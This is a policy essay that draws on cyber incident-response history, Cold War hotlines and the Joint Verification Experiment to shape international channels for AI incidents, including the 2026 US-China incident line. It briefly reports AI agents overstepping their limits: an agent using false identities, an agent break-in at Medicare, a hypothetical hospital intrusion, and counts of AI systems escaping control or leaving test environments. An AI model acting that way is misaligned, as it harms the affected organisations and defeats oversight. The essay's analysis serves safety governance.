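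In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed an association, which they renamed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) two years later. Nine of the eleven founders were US government agencies. FIRST became international slowly. In September 1996, 42 of its 59 members were still American. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010.

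Teams outside the United States often began because of a particular break-in. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. NASA contacted CERT/CC and the Danish computing centre that ran the network, and the centre and the police found the hackers. The region's academic network set up its own response team that summer. Australian universities had a stronger incentive, since NASA subsidised their internet connection and they feared losing research funding if attacks kept coming from their machines. American teams wanted partners abroad because attacks came from there, and the partners wanted to stay connected. AI evaluators have had fewer shared emergencies to bring them together, at least until 2026.

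### Vouching for strangers

Eleven teams make 55 possible pairs, few enough for most of the people involved to get to know each other. By December 2025, FIRST had 830 teams in 113 countries (Knowles, 2025, *Zyxel joins FIRST, boosting global product security role*). That makes about 344,000 pairs, so most members have to deal with people they have never met.

FIRST responded by having members vouch for newcomers. An applicant needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee, and had to describe whom it served and how it kept messages secure. Today FIRST requires two sponsors and estimates that its 15-step application process takes about seven months, which is too long for a team that applies during an emergency.

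The responders also found an easy way to check who was contacting them. Encryption software called PGP lets people sign messages so that recipients can verify the sender, if the two have already exchanged keys. FIRST's 1996 conference included a party at which members verified each other's keys, and by 1998 every applicant had to supply a key. Evaluators could verify each other's keys in an afternoon. They have a new reason to do so, because an AI agent used false identities in the British institute's own incident in July 2026, and an agent that could imitate a foreign colleague might mislead an investigation.

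European teams wanted more assurance than a sponsor's word. From 2000 a service called Trusted Introducer listed teams it recognised as legitimate and, for a fee, accredited those that met good practices. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. An earlier project, EuroCERT, had tried to coordinate Europe's teams from a central office and closed in 1999 after two years. Some teams thought it too "top-down" and felt it competed with them. The teams also never agreed on whether it should pass on messages or help handle incidents. Anyone proposing a central office for AI incidents would have to settle that question early.

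Don Stikvoort, who helped to run Trusted Introducer, regards accreditation as a condition for trust but thinks that people build the trust itself in person. When European teams set up a two-day training course, participants asked for more time together, and the organisers added a social evening. Slayton and Clarke conclude that the closest relationships stayed within regions, where people could meet often. Their account draws on the memories of people who built these institutions and may overstate how much friendship mattered, but the training records and membership figures fit it.

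The ten members of the AI evaluators' Network form only 45 pairs, so for now they are closer to FIRST in 1990 than to FIRST today. They can probably manage without accreditation if their technical staff meet regularly. But a channel that depends on a personal relationship between two people can end when one of them takes a job at an AI company. Dominioni and Hinkel, who gathered interviews and written answers from 12 national teams in 2025, found that high staff turnover weakens relationships between teams.

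The teams sometimes cooperated when their governments were on bad terms. In the early 2000s, nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites over wartime grievances. Response teams and internet providers from the three countries still held a joint drill in 2004, a year before officials agreed that the teams should cooperate. By 2006 the drill included 15 teams from 13 Asia-Pacific economies. All three countries had an interest in stopping attacks by private hackers, which made cooperation easier than it would be if one government suspected another of an attack.

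*CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity* (Tanczer, Brass and Carr, 2018) contrasts response teams' daily work with slow negotiations between states. It describes the teams as an epistemic community, a group of experts who share methods and standards of evidence. Carr has warned that a team can become less effective if it works closely with intelligence agencies, according to Digital Watch's *International cooperation between CERTS*. GPPi's *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015) urges governments never to use response teams for offensive operations, as a United Nations group of experts had already recommended. This advice is awkward for AI evaluators because intelligence agencies are interested in the best evidence about a model's hacking skill, and in the United States one of them now helps to run the classified testing process.

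### Deciding who else may know

A team that trusts another enough to send it information still has to control where that information goes next. The usual method is the Traffic Light Protocol, which SecurityWeek traces to a British government centre in 1999. The sender puts one of four labels on a message, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first. The definitions in the table come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, version 2.0, and the examples are invented.

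| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients | An unpatched flaw in the company's test environment |
| Amber + Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Extracts from the agent's transcripts |
| Amber | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Commands that other hospitals should look for in their logs |
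| Green | The wider professional community, but not the public | A general description of how the agent got in |
| Clear | Anyone | News that a patch is available |

"Amber + Strict" is a narrower form of amber. The difference matters here because a national response team's clients include the organisations it protects. If A's team sends the suspicious commands to B's team under plain amber, B's team can warn its other hospitals the same day, which the strict form would not allow.

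A technician in B who receives a message labelled red is not allowed to show it to the health minister, even if the minister is deciding whether to treat the break-in as an attack. The two governments could agree beforehand that a few facts, such as whether A has found a matching agent, will always go to named officials.

The protocol is easy to adopt partly because it imposes few obligations. It is not a formal classification system, and it does not override freedom of information laws. If a recipient ignores a label, the sender's main remedy is to share less next time. That may be enough between teams that expect to need each other every month. It protects an AI company's trade secrets less well, because disclosure cannot be undone, so evaluators would probably need contracts as well as labels.

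### Why a common format was not enough

In 2000, European teams also began work on a standard format for describing incidents, later called IODEF, so that one team's computer could read another's reports. The British and Dutch academic teams planned a small pilot and tried to keep the group small, but the work moved to an international standards body. More contributors added more features, and the standard that came out in December 2007 had so many options that Stikvoort joked about it.

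The format worked only between partners that had first agreed exactly how to fill it in. Nine partners did this for a European early-warning project and automated some of their exchanges. Elsewhere, teams developed incompatible versions, and many European teams abandoned the format because they found it too cumbersome.

The OECD's form for AI incidents carries a similar risk. Most of its fields are optional, so two evaluators could both use it correctly and still send each other records that do not match. The response teams' experience suggests starting with two or three countries, a short list of fields and some practice records, and writing down every disagreement about what a field means. A larger group can adopt the format once it works.

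### Three levels in Europe

The European Union has the most developed arrangement for connecting technical teams with the politicians who need their findings. The *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) describes three levels. At the technical level, national teams exchange information through the CSIRTs Network. At the middle level, the officials who manage cyber crises in each country belong to EU-CyCLONe, which passes information between the technical teams and the politicians. At the top, ministers coordinate through the Council of the European Union, whose presidency decides when to activate the EU's general procedures for political crises.

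Governments remain primarily responsible for incidents on their own territory. CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, admits in *EU cyber crisis management 2.0* that the whole system could overwhelm a newcomer. But much of it consists of simple things that somebody has to maintain, such as EU-CyCLONe's current list of crisis officials and their contact details. The technical teams also exchange information voluntarily outside emergencies, so they already know each other when one begins.

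AI evaluators have an equivalent of only the bottom level of Europe's system. The members of the Network know each other's technical staff, but there is no body of crisis officials above them. If there were one, as in Europe, it would at least be obvious who should receive an evaluator's finding next.

The system might react too slowly to the hospital case, though. The Council counts an incident as large-scale if it overwhelms one member state or has a significant impact on at least two. An agent that copied files at one hospital would do neither. The national teams could still discuss it voluntarily, but the definition doesn't account for the danger that a government may mistake an accident for an attack. The health regulations handle this better because their criteria include whether an event is unexpected.

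The Council also asks governments not to create separate bodies for particular sectors that would duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a break-in by an AI agent is still a cyber incident. Evaluators could join the existing calls between response teams instead of building a parallel system.

### What the exercises measured

Since 2010 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has tested these arrangements in exercises called Cyber Europe. The 2024 exercise simulated attacks on energy companies over two days in June. About 5,000 people took part, and the organisers sent them some 28,000 simulated events, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024*.

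In ENISA's after-action report, *Cyber Europe AAR 2024*, 92 per cent of players said the exercise had significantly improved their readiness. Of those who had played in earlier years, 60 per cent felt prepared or extremely prepared for this one, compared with 30 per cent of newcomers.

These figures mostly record what people thought, because ENISA collected them through surveys before and after the exercise, interviews and observers. They do not show that anyone would respond faster to a real attack. The comparison with newcomers is also hard to interpret, because returning players may have learned from earlier exercises or may come from organisations with more staff and money. The question was about readiness for an exercise, and people naturally find an exercise easier the second time. At least 64 per cent of players answered, which is a good response rate, but those who did not may have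 been less enthusiastic.

The faults that ENISA found are more informative, because participants had no obvious reason to invent them. The main problems were unclear roles and insufficient preparation. Some teams shared information readily and others held back, even in a simulation where sharing carried no risk. Players also felt less prepared than their teams' planners had expected. An evaluator's director might likewise overestimate how well staff could handle an AI incident.

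No study seems to compare how quickly trained and untrained teams responded to a real incident. Such a study would be difficult because large incidents are rare and no two are alike. ENISA suggests a more practical approach, replaying parts of a scenario after organisations have made changes to see whether the changes worked. If the organisers also recorded times, they could see whether a team found the right contact faster in the second run, for example in ten minutes instead of three hours. Randomly choosing half the teams to practise between the two runs would separate the effect of practice from that of already knowing the scenario.

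Technical teams and senior officials have sometimes practised separately. ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* describes crisis executives working through a continuation of the energy scenario while technical experts observed. The 2026 exercise combined the two levels more fully. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*, it used a scenario of attacks on transport to test both the revised blueprint and a new reserve of incident-response services that countries can call on. ENISA planned to publish its analysis later.

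### Two real emergencies

In May 2017, the WannaCry worm tested the teams on a larger scale than any exercise had. It encrypted the files on a computer and demanded a ransom, and it spread to about 150 countries within days. European teams used their agreed procedures for cooperation, which ENISA called the first such case at EU level. But Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher working outside those procedures, did the most to stop the worm. On the first day, he registered a web address he had found in its code. The worm checked that address before spreading and stopped if it got an answer.

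Hutchins could do this because the worm left a complete copy of itself on every machine it infected. Any competent analyst could take it apart without permission from its makers. The international network helped spread warnings and advice, but it is hard to say how much longer the crisis would have lasted without it.

The WannaCry attack is clearer evidence about domestic preparation, since better contacts with foreign teams would not have solved any of the problems it exposed in England. It disrupted at least a third of the country's hospital trusts, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally. It was not immediately clear who should lead the response, and staff resorted to telephones and WhatsApp because email was shut down.

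The attack also shows that verification can come long before attribution. Within a day, analysts knew what the worm did and which flaw it used. The American and British governments formally blamed North Korea in December, seven months later. Governments could protect their hospitals without knowing who was responsible, because the fix was the same whoever had written the worm.

Log4Shell was a flaw in a free piece of software built into thousands of products, often without their owners' knowledge. A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately to the maintainers on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and attackers began using it almost at once. The Dutch national centre started a public list of affected products, and people in other countries contributed to it. The list saved each team from asking every supplier separately.

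An American review board of officials and company experts studied the response and reported in July 2022. It knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but found no authoritative source on how often attackers had used it. Few reported attacks could mean that the response worked, that attackers were less interested than people feared, or that many victims never noticed. The case does show that strangers can quickly divide up a huge job when the evidence is open to anyone, as the faulty code was and as open-weight models are.

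### Contact lists and joint findings

Evaluators could easily copy two other practices from this field. In May 2024 the United Nations opened a directory of national contact points for serious cyber incidents. Each government may name both a diplomatic and a technical contact, and more than 100 have named at least one. The UN sends these contacts test messages about every six months to see whether they respond.

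Even a basic check like a test message is useful, because OpenAI's notice to Australia sat unread in a public mailbox until the next day. Dominioni and Hinkel found that some national teams have no working relationship with their own foreign ministries, and naming two kinds of contact also addresses that weakness. A prompt reply shows only that somebody reads the messages, so evaluators could use a harder test. One side would send a sample log without warning and ask the other to reply within a day with the log's hash, the name of the official who can approve a release, and the time it took to reach that person.

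The second practice is the joint advisory, a technical warning that agencies of several countries publish together. On 22 December 2021, less than two weeks after the Log4Shell vulnerability became public, American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies issued joint advice on it. This was quick for five governments, and they could give advice on patching without accusing anyone.

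Advisories that name a culprit can take much longer. In July 2024 Australia's cyber agency led a warning about APT40, a hacking group it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Agencies from seven other countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, signed it. The warning described investigations of two break-ins from 2022 at unnamed Australian organisations. The agencies said they had chosen older cases to give the victims time to repair their systems.

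A joint finding on an AI incident could follow this format, describing what the agent did in enough detail for other organisations to search their own logs, but leaving out the victim's name and any flaw that somebody could still exploit. Readers could then check part of the finding themselves.

The eight signatories of the APT40 advisory did not necessarily each investigate the case. The detailed evidence came from Australia, and the text does not show how much of it each partner had examined. A minister reading a joint AI finding would want to know how much each evaluator had checked. The signatories could attach a short table showing which evaluators had read the transcripts, which had rerun the model and which had relied on a partner's findings. The British and American evaluators have already published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, so adding such a table would be a modest extension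 of their work.

### The members that FIRST suspended

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a list that restricted its dealings with American firms. That September FIRST reluctantly suspended Huawei's response team. It told Fierce Network that companies such as Huawei ought to be able to take part, but that it had to comply with American export rules. CFR's *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) explains that it was unclear whether information shared inside the forum counted as a restricted export.

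Huawei lost access to the forum's discussion groups and to an automated system for sharing information about malware. FIRST called the suspension temporary, but more than six years later the directory of TF-CSIRT, the European association of response teams, still listed Huawei as outside FIRST. Huawei also applied twice for European accreditation, failing in 2020 and 2024.

Russian teams followed in 2022. RU-CERT had held European accreditation since 2005, and TF-CSIRT records its suspension on 28 February, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March FIRST notified a team at the Russian security company Kaspersky that it was suspended. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) objected that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet critical of FIRST, lists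 seven other Russian teams as suspended and says Belarus was treated the same way. American and Russian national teams had revived a direct line only the year before, according to PIR Center's *Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy*.

Many members would have found it hard to keep sharing details of their defences with teams in a country that was attacking Ukraine's networks and cities. But the suspensions support the sceptics' main prediction, because years of routine exchange did not keep the forum open to everyone when relations between governments collapsed. The Huawei case is perhaps more worrying for evaluators, because it happened in peacetime and the forum's leaders opposed the result. Export rules could just as easily restrict information about an American AI model.

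Governments could reduce that risk with a standing exemption for a short list of incident facts, so that no evaluator needs legal advice during an emergency. They could also keep the contact list separate from the forum. Huawei's team lost its access to shared information, but anyone who urgently needs to reach it still can, because the European directory lists it with an encryption key and it joined an association of African and Islamic countries' teams in 2021.

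Political pressure usually takes milder forms than expulsion. Dominioni and Hinkel's interviews describe teams that withhold help from countries with a different foreign policy, trade information only for something in return, or answer a request only after the incident starts to affect them too. Their sample was small and included a Russian team and several from American allies. A partner that answers but shares less than it knows may be harder for an evaluator to deal with than one that has left, because the evaluator could mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

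### Who holds the evidence

Much of this cooperation worked because each team could examine its own side's machines. When NASA reported the Danish hackers, it had the records of the attempts, and the Danish computing centre could search its own network for the people responsible. They only had to compare what they found, and neither had to give the other access to its systems.

The hospital case starts the same way. B's response team can confirm the break-in and send A the network addresses, which A's team can trace to the AI company. This needs hardly any new arrangements.

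The comparison weakens after that. WannaCry's victims had the worm on their disks, but both governments need the company's model and records to learn what the agent was trying to do or whether a fix works.

Response teams also have some experience of depending on companies. Normally only the maker of a closed-source program can repair it, and CERT/CC's original goals included helping suppliers fix flaws. Companies later set up their own response teams, and by 1996 these were the largest group in FIRST, with 23 of its 59 members. A task force worried that competition and confidentiality agreements would stop them from sharing information. The worry seems to have faded, partly because people moved between universities, government and business and kept their contacts. AI developers could likewise give their incident teams a permanent place in the channel, with a named person B can call directly.

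Software suppliers had a commercial reason to cooperate, since customers wanted the patch. An AI company that hands over a transcript may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit or a fine, so it is likely to be much more willing to explain how to block an agent than why the agent was there.

Cyber response teams also have reason to contact each other more often than AI evaluators do. They handle break-ins every week, and the minor ones keep them in touch, while the Network's joint tests have been far rarer. Between tests, evaluators could contact each other about minor matters, such as a bug in shared testing software or an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment.

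## Lines between rival governments and the US-China incident channel

Allied evaluators can send each other small technical queries whenever they like. Even a small query between the United States and China may look like an attempt to learn about the other side's models, and either government may stop answering as a political signal. But some rivals have kept communication lines open for decades, and American and Soviet scientists once measured each other's nuclear explosions.

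### Which lines stayed open

The Washington–Moscow hotline was first used seriously in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to help the ship and not to join the war. Soviet vessels shadowing the American fleet could see where the aircraft went, so Moscow could check this message more easily than most messages on a crisis line.

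| Line and starting year | Ordinary use | Under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Operators exchange test messages around the clock | Leaders used it in 1967 and in later crises |
| US–Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 | Notices that arms treaties require | Russia stopped most notices in 2023 but promised to keep announcing missile launches |
| US–China leaders' hotline, 1998 | Occasional calls | Beijing did not answer in 1999 or 2001 |
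| US–China maritime consultations, 1998 | Regular meetings of military officers | China cancelled them in 2022, and they resumed in 2024 |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Calls with 48 hours' notice | Idle in 2022 and 2023 |
| US–Russian cyber line, 2013 | Notices about cyber incidents, sent through the Centers | Washington used it in 2016, and Moscow denied the accusation |

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the best example of a line that routine work kept open. Duty officers in the State Department and the Russian defence ministry send each other formatted text messages at any hour, such as notices that a missile has moved or that a test launch is coming. Under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices in 12 years, or nearly six a day. The officers did not need a minister's permission for each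 notice because the treaty already required it to be sent. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, it said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both sides had an interest in those notices because a test launch can look like the start of an attack.

Presidents Obama and Putin added cyber incidents to the Centers' work in June 2013. They also agreed on a telephone line between senior security officials and on exchanges between the two national response teams. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the Centers to warn Moscow about hacking aimed at the American election. The Washington Post later reported that Russia confirmed receipt the next day and replied after the election with a denial. The channel worked, but the reply gave Washington no information it could check.

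China's record is worse. Besides leaving the calls of 1999 and 2001 unanswered, it left the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Elmgren and Koh point out that China never formally suspended the link. But after the Taiwan visit it cancelled several related military talks, which made the link unusable in practice. China stayed silent partly to show displeasure. The silence may also reflect how decisions are made in Beijing, where an official who answers the phone before the leadership has settled on a position takes a personal risk. Some Chinese officials have also argued that crisis arrangements encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

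The maritime consultations have lasted longer. Naval and air officers have met under a 1998 agreement to discuss how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. The agreement did not prevent the 2001 collision near Hainan, but the two sides met under it that September to discuss how to avoid another. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 and resumed them in April 2024. Godek and Elmgren treat the consultations as a precedent for AI talks. That seems fair for a forum whose job is to agree on definitions and review old incidents, but a forum that can be suspended for 20 months is no use in an emergency.

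Routine use may help keep a line open, but the Russian and Chinese cases also differ in other ways. Moscow had signed treaties that gave both sides something to lose, and the US and Russian arsenals were roughly equal. Routine traffic may be as much a result of that bargain as a cause of the line's survival. The Centers do show that duty officers can keep working through very bad relations if somebody senior has told them beforehand exactly what they may send.

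### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither ratified it for 16 years, in large part because they could not agree on how to measure the size of an explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic waves. The usual formula is m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude recorded at distant stations, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to explosions of known size. The Americans had plenty of those in Nevada. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan.

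The difference is about 0.35 of a magnitude unit, and b is about 0.75. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or 2.9. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 440 kilotons.

During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists outside the government thought the correction for geology was too small and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The CIA lowered its own estimates of Soviet yields in 1986. The administration still pressed for on-site measurement with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians run a cable down a hole close to the bomb and send electrical pulses along it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, so the pulses return sooner, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield. Soviet officials preferred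 seismic measurement, which would not bring American technicians and their instruments within metres of a Soviet warhead. Critics in Washington suspected that the administration was asking for an intrusive method to delay further limits on testing.

The two governments settled it by trying both methods on the same explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Talks opened in November 1987, and scientists from each country toured the other's test site in January. On 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists and their instruments at the Nevada site, the Americans set off a bomb named Kearsarge. On 14 September the Soviets did the same for an American team near Semipalatinsk. Hosts and visitors both took cable measurements, and both countries recorded the seismic waves at their own stations. They also exchanged the yields of a few earlier tests so that analysts could calibrate the old records.

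The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström used seismic waves to estimate the Soviet explosion at a little over 110 kilotons, close to what the teams on the site had measured. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules for the treaty in June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it took effect that December, 27 months after the explosion in Kazakhstan. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could now bring its own cables. The visitors had to bring two identical sets of equipment. The host chose which set they would use and kept the other to inspect for hidden sensors.

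The experiment deserves only part of the credit, because relations had already improved enough to make it possible. By 1988 Gorbachev wanted agreements and Reagan was willing to sign them. Private scientists had also started earlier, in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The treaty's inspection rules came too late for any American team to use its right to measure a Soviet test, since the Soviet Union held its last one in October 1990.

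Even so, this is the best case on record for joint measurement between rivals. An accusation of cheating had rested partly on a calibration error that honest analysts on either side could make without knowing it. The gap between South Korea's and Singapore's results on the same AI agent had a similar cause. If American and Chinese evaluators had never tested the same model, each could mistake the other's odd figures for a lie.

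An AI agent, however, is much harder to measure than a bomb. Yield is one physical quantity, and the host cannot swap the explosion for another while the visitors' cable is in the ground, whereas a company can swap a model in seconds. Calibration also goes out of date sooner for an agent. The results of 1988 helped analysts reinterpret tests from the 1970s because the rock under Kazakhstan does not change from one decade to the next, but what two evaluators learn about one agent may not apply to its next version.

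Evaluators visiting a rival's computers could apply one detail of the treaty's rules directly, by bringing two copies of their testing software and letting the host pick one to run and one to take apart.

### Practising for a treaty that did not exist

Seismologists had been working together across the Cold War divide for longer than that. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which would design a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests, even though there was no comprehensive test ban to verify and no prospect of one soon.

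The group held its first big trial in late 1984, when relations were poor. Stations in 37 countries sent in their readings over a network that weather services used. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings of the waves, which are far more informative than summary readings. A third began in January 1995 with a prototype data centre in Virginia. When governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in September 1996, they could include a monitoring system that had already been tested.

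The group lasted partly because it avoided the questions that divided its governments. Its members worked on how to exchange and process data, and left others to argue about whether a ban was desirable or the monitoring would be good enough. Similarly, the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna sends member states recordings and analysis, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. Evaluators in rival countries could separate verification from attribution in the same way.

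Despite twenty years of preparation, the treaty has still not entered into force, because several governments, including those of the United States and China, have not ratified it. The stations operate anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

Seismologists could detect explosions in other countries without those countries' permission, so every country had its own data to exchange. AI evaluators lack that advantage. China has no instrument that would detect an escape inside an American company's test network, so a Chinese evaluator would often have nothing to exchange until the agent reached China. Rival evaluators could still copy the seismologists' trials by sending each other invented incident logs a few times a year and measuring how long it took to get a sensible answer.

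### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The first official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese side treated that as an academic worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the dialogue then lapsed until Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

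Trump and Xi discussed the idea again in Beijing in May without making it formal. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that less than two weeks earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless but still attended the meeting.

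The leaders endorsed the plan during Xi's state visit later that week. Each government published its own version. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains Beijing's, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
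| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump thought Xi liked the term, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference is probably harmless, unless someone later argues that the term excludes ordinary agents and that a break-in to a website by one of them therefore need not be reported.

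The two governments put nothing more about the line in writing. In the same document, the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, but gave no details about that either.

### What the agreement leaves open

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

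The threshold is the hardest of these to set. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, cites a British institute that had counted 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control in the year to August, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. If the two governments reported every case, the serious ones would be hard to pick out, but if they reported only catastrophes, they would hardly ever use the line. Huxiu also describes a dispute about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. If Washington alone decides, it controls when China hears about a threat.

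Bessent has not described the scope consistently. In September, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, the worries were runaway agents and non-state groups. By November he was describing a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. If a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American bank, the incident would involve a Chinese model, but Beijing might not know about the attack and would not be responsible for the criminal.

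There are also errors that no model evaluator would see. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. The Pentagon would not comment, China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter, and neither government has connected it with the new line. If the story is right, it is the sort of AI incident most likely to start a fight between the two countries. Calling Beijing would have meant admitting that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake, which officials in Washington seem very unlikely to volunteer.

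Chinese commentators seem to want a firmer arrangement than the American one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in ifeng's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题* (2026), considers notification technically feasible and notes that experts from the two countries had already discussed it in unofficial talks. Sun would begin with the scope and the contacts and insist on reciprocity. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, goes further. It calls for agreement on which incidents each side must report, how soon and with what information, and on what happens to a side that fails to report. The last item would make notification obligatory rather than voluntary, a shift that American critics of the talks fear.

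### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent raised expectations in a speech on 10 November, saying the two countries would use the dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American side expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

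Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi said more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account includes a procedure for the incident line.

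The promised dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting, and it is unclear whether it happened. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gives the date as 27 November, with He and Bessent in charge, and seems to be the only report of that date. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. As of 5 December, there is no public record that officials met on the 27th, or of any agreed trigger, list of contacts or exchange of evaluation methods. They may have met quietly, but another government or a company still could not look up whom to call.

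If evaluators do exchange methods, the first exchange will probably be modest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Much of that is already public, since American and British evaluators publish their guidance and some of their software. Officials would learn more about each other than about testing, including who does this work, what terms they use and whether they respond to messages.

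Before 1988, American and Soviet seismologists also did little more than exchange papers, while their governments argued about the yields of nuclear tests. The next step would be to measure the same thing. Evaluators in both countries could take one open-weight model from each, say Google's Gemma and Moonshot's Kimi, test how often each model leaves its assigned task, and compare logs. Neither side would have to hand over a secret model. The exercise would also formally meet the Chinese demand for reciprocity, although American testers can already examine the strongest Chinese models, while nobody in China can examine the strongest American ones.

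China would have to decide whether a regulator or a member institution of its AI safety association does the testing.

Any line also depends on what governments learn from their own companies, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's break-in at Medicare. On 3 December six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will also announce a process for controls to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. Better monitoring would give Washington more to report, but the accord is voluntary and its published commitments do not include informing foreign governments.

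### Two designs from one think tank

IAPS has published two designs for contact on AI incidents. They share an author, Karson Elmgren, and do different jobs.

Elmgren and Koh propose a line for emergencies, meaning sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large response. It would not cover slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. Civilian staff would keep the line in routine use and sort messages into three tiers, each with its own procedures. Elmgren and Koh want both governments to recognise the line formally and provide for its renewal, so that it is harder to let lapse. They borrow the staffing arrangement from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. An American "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, as the nuclear centre has a diplomat in charge and a serving military officer as deputy.

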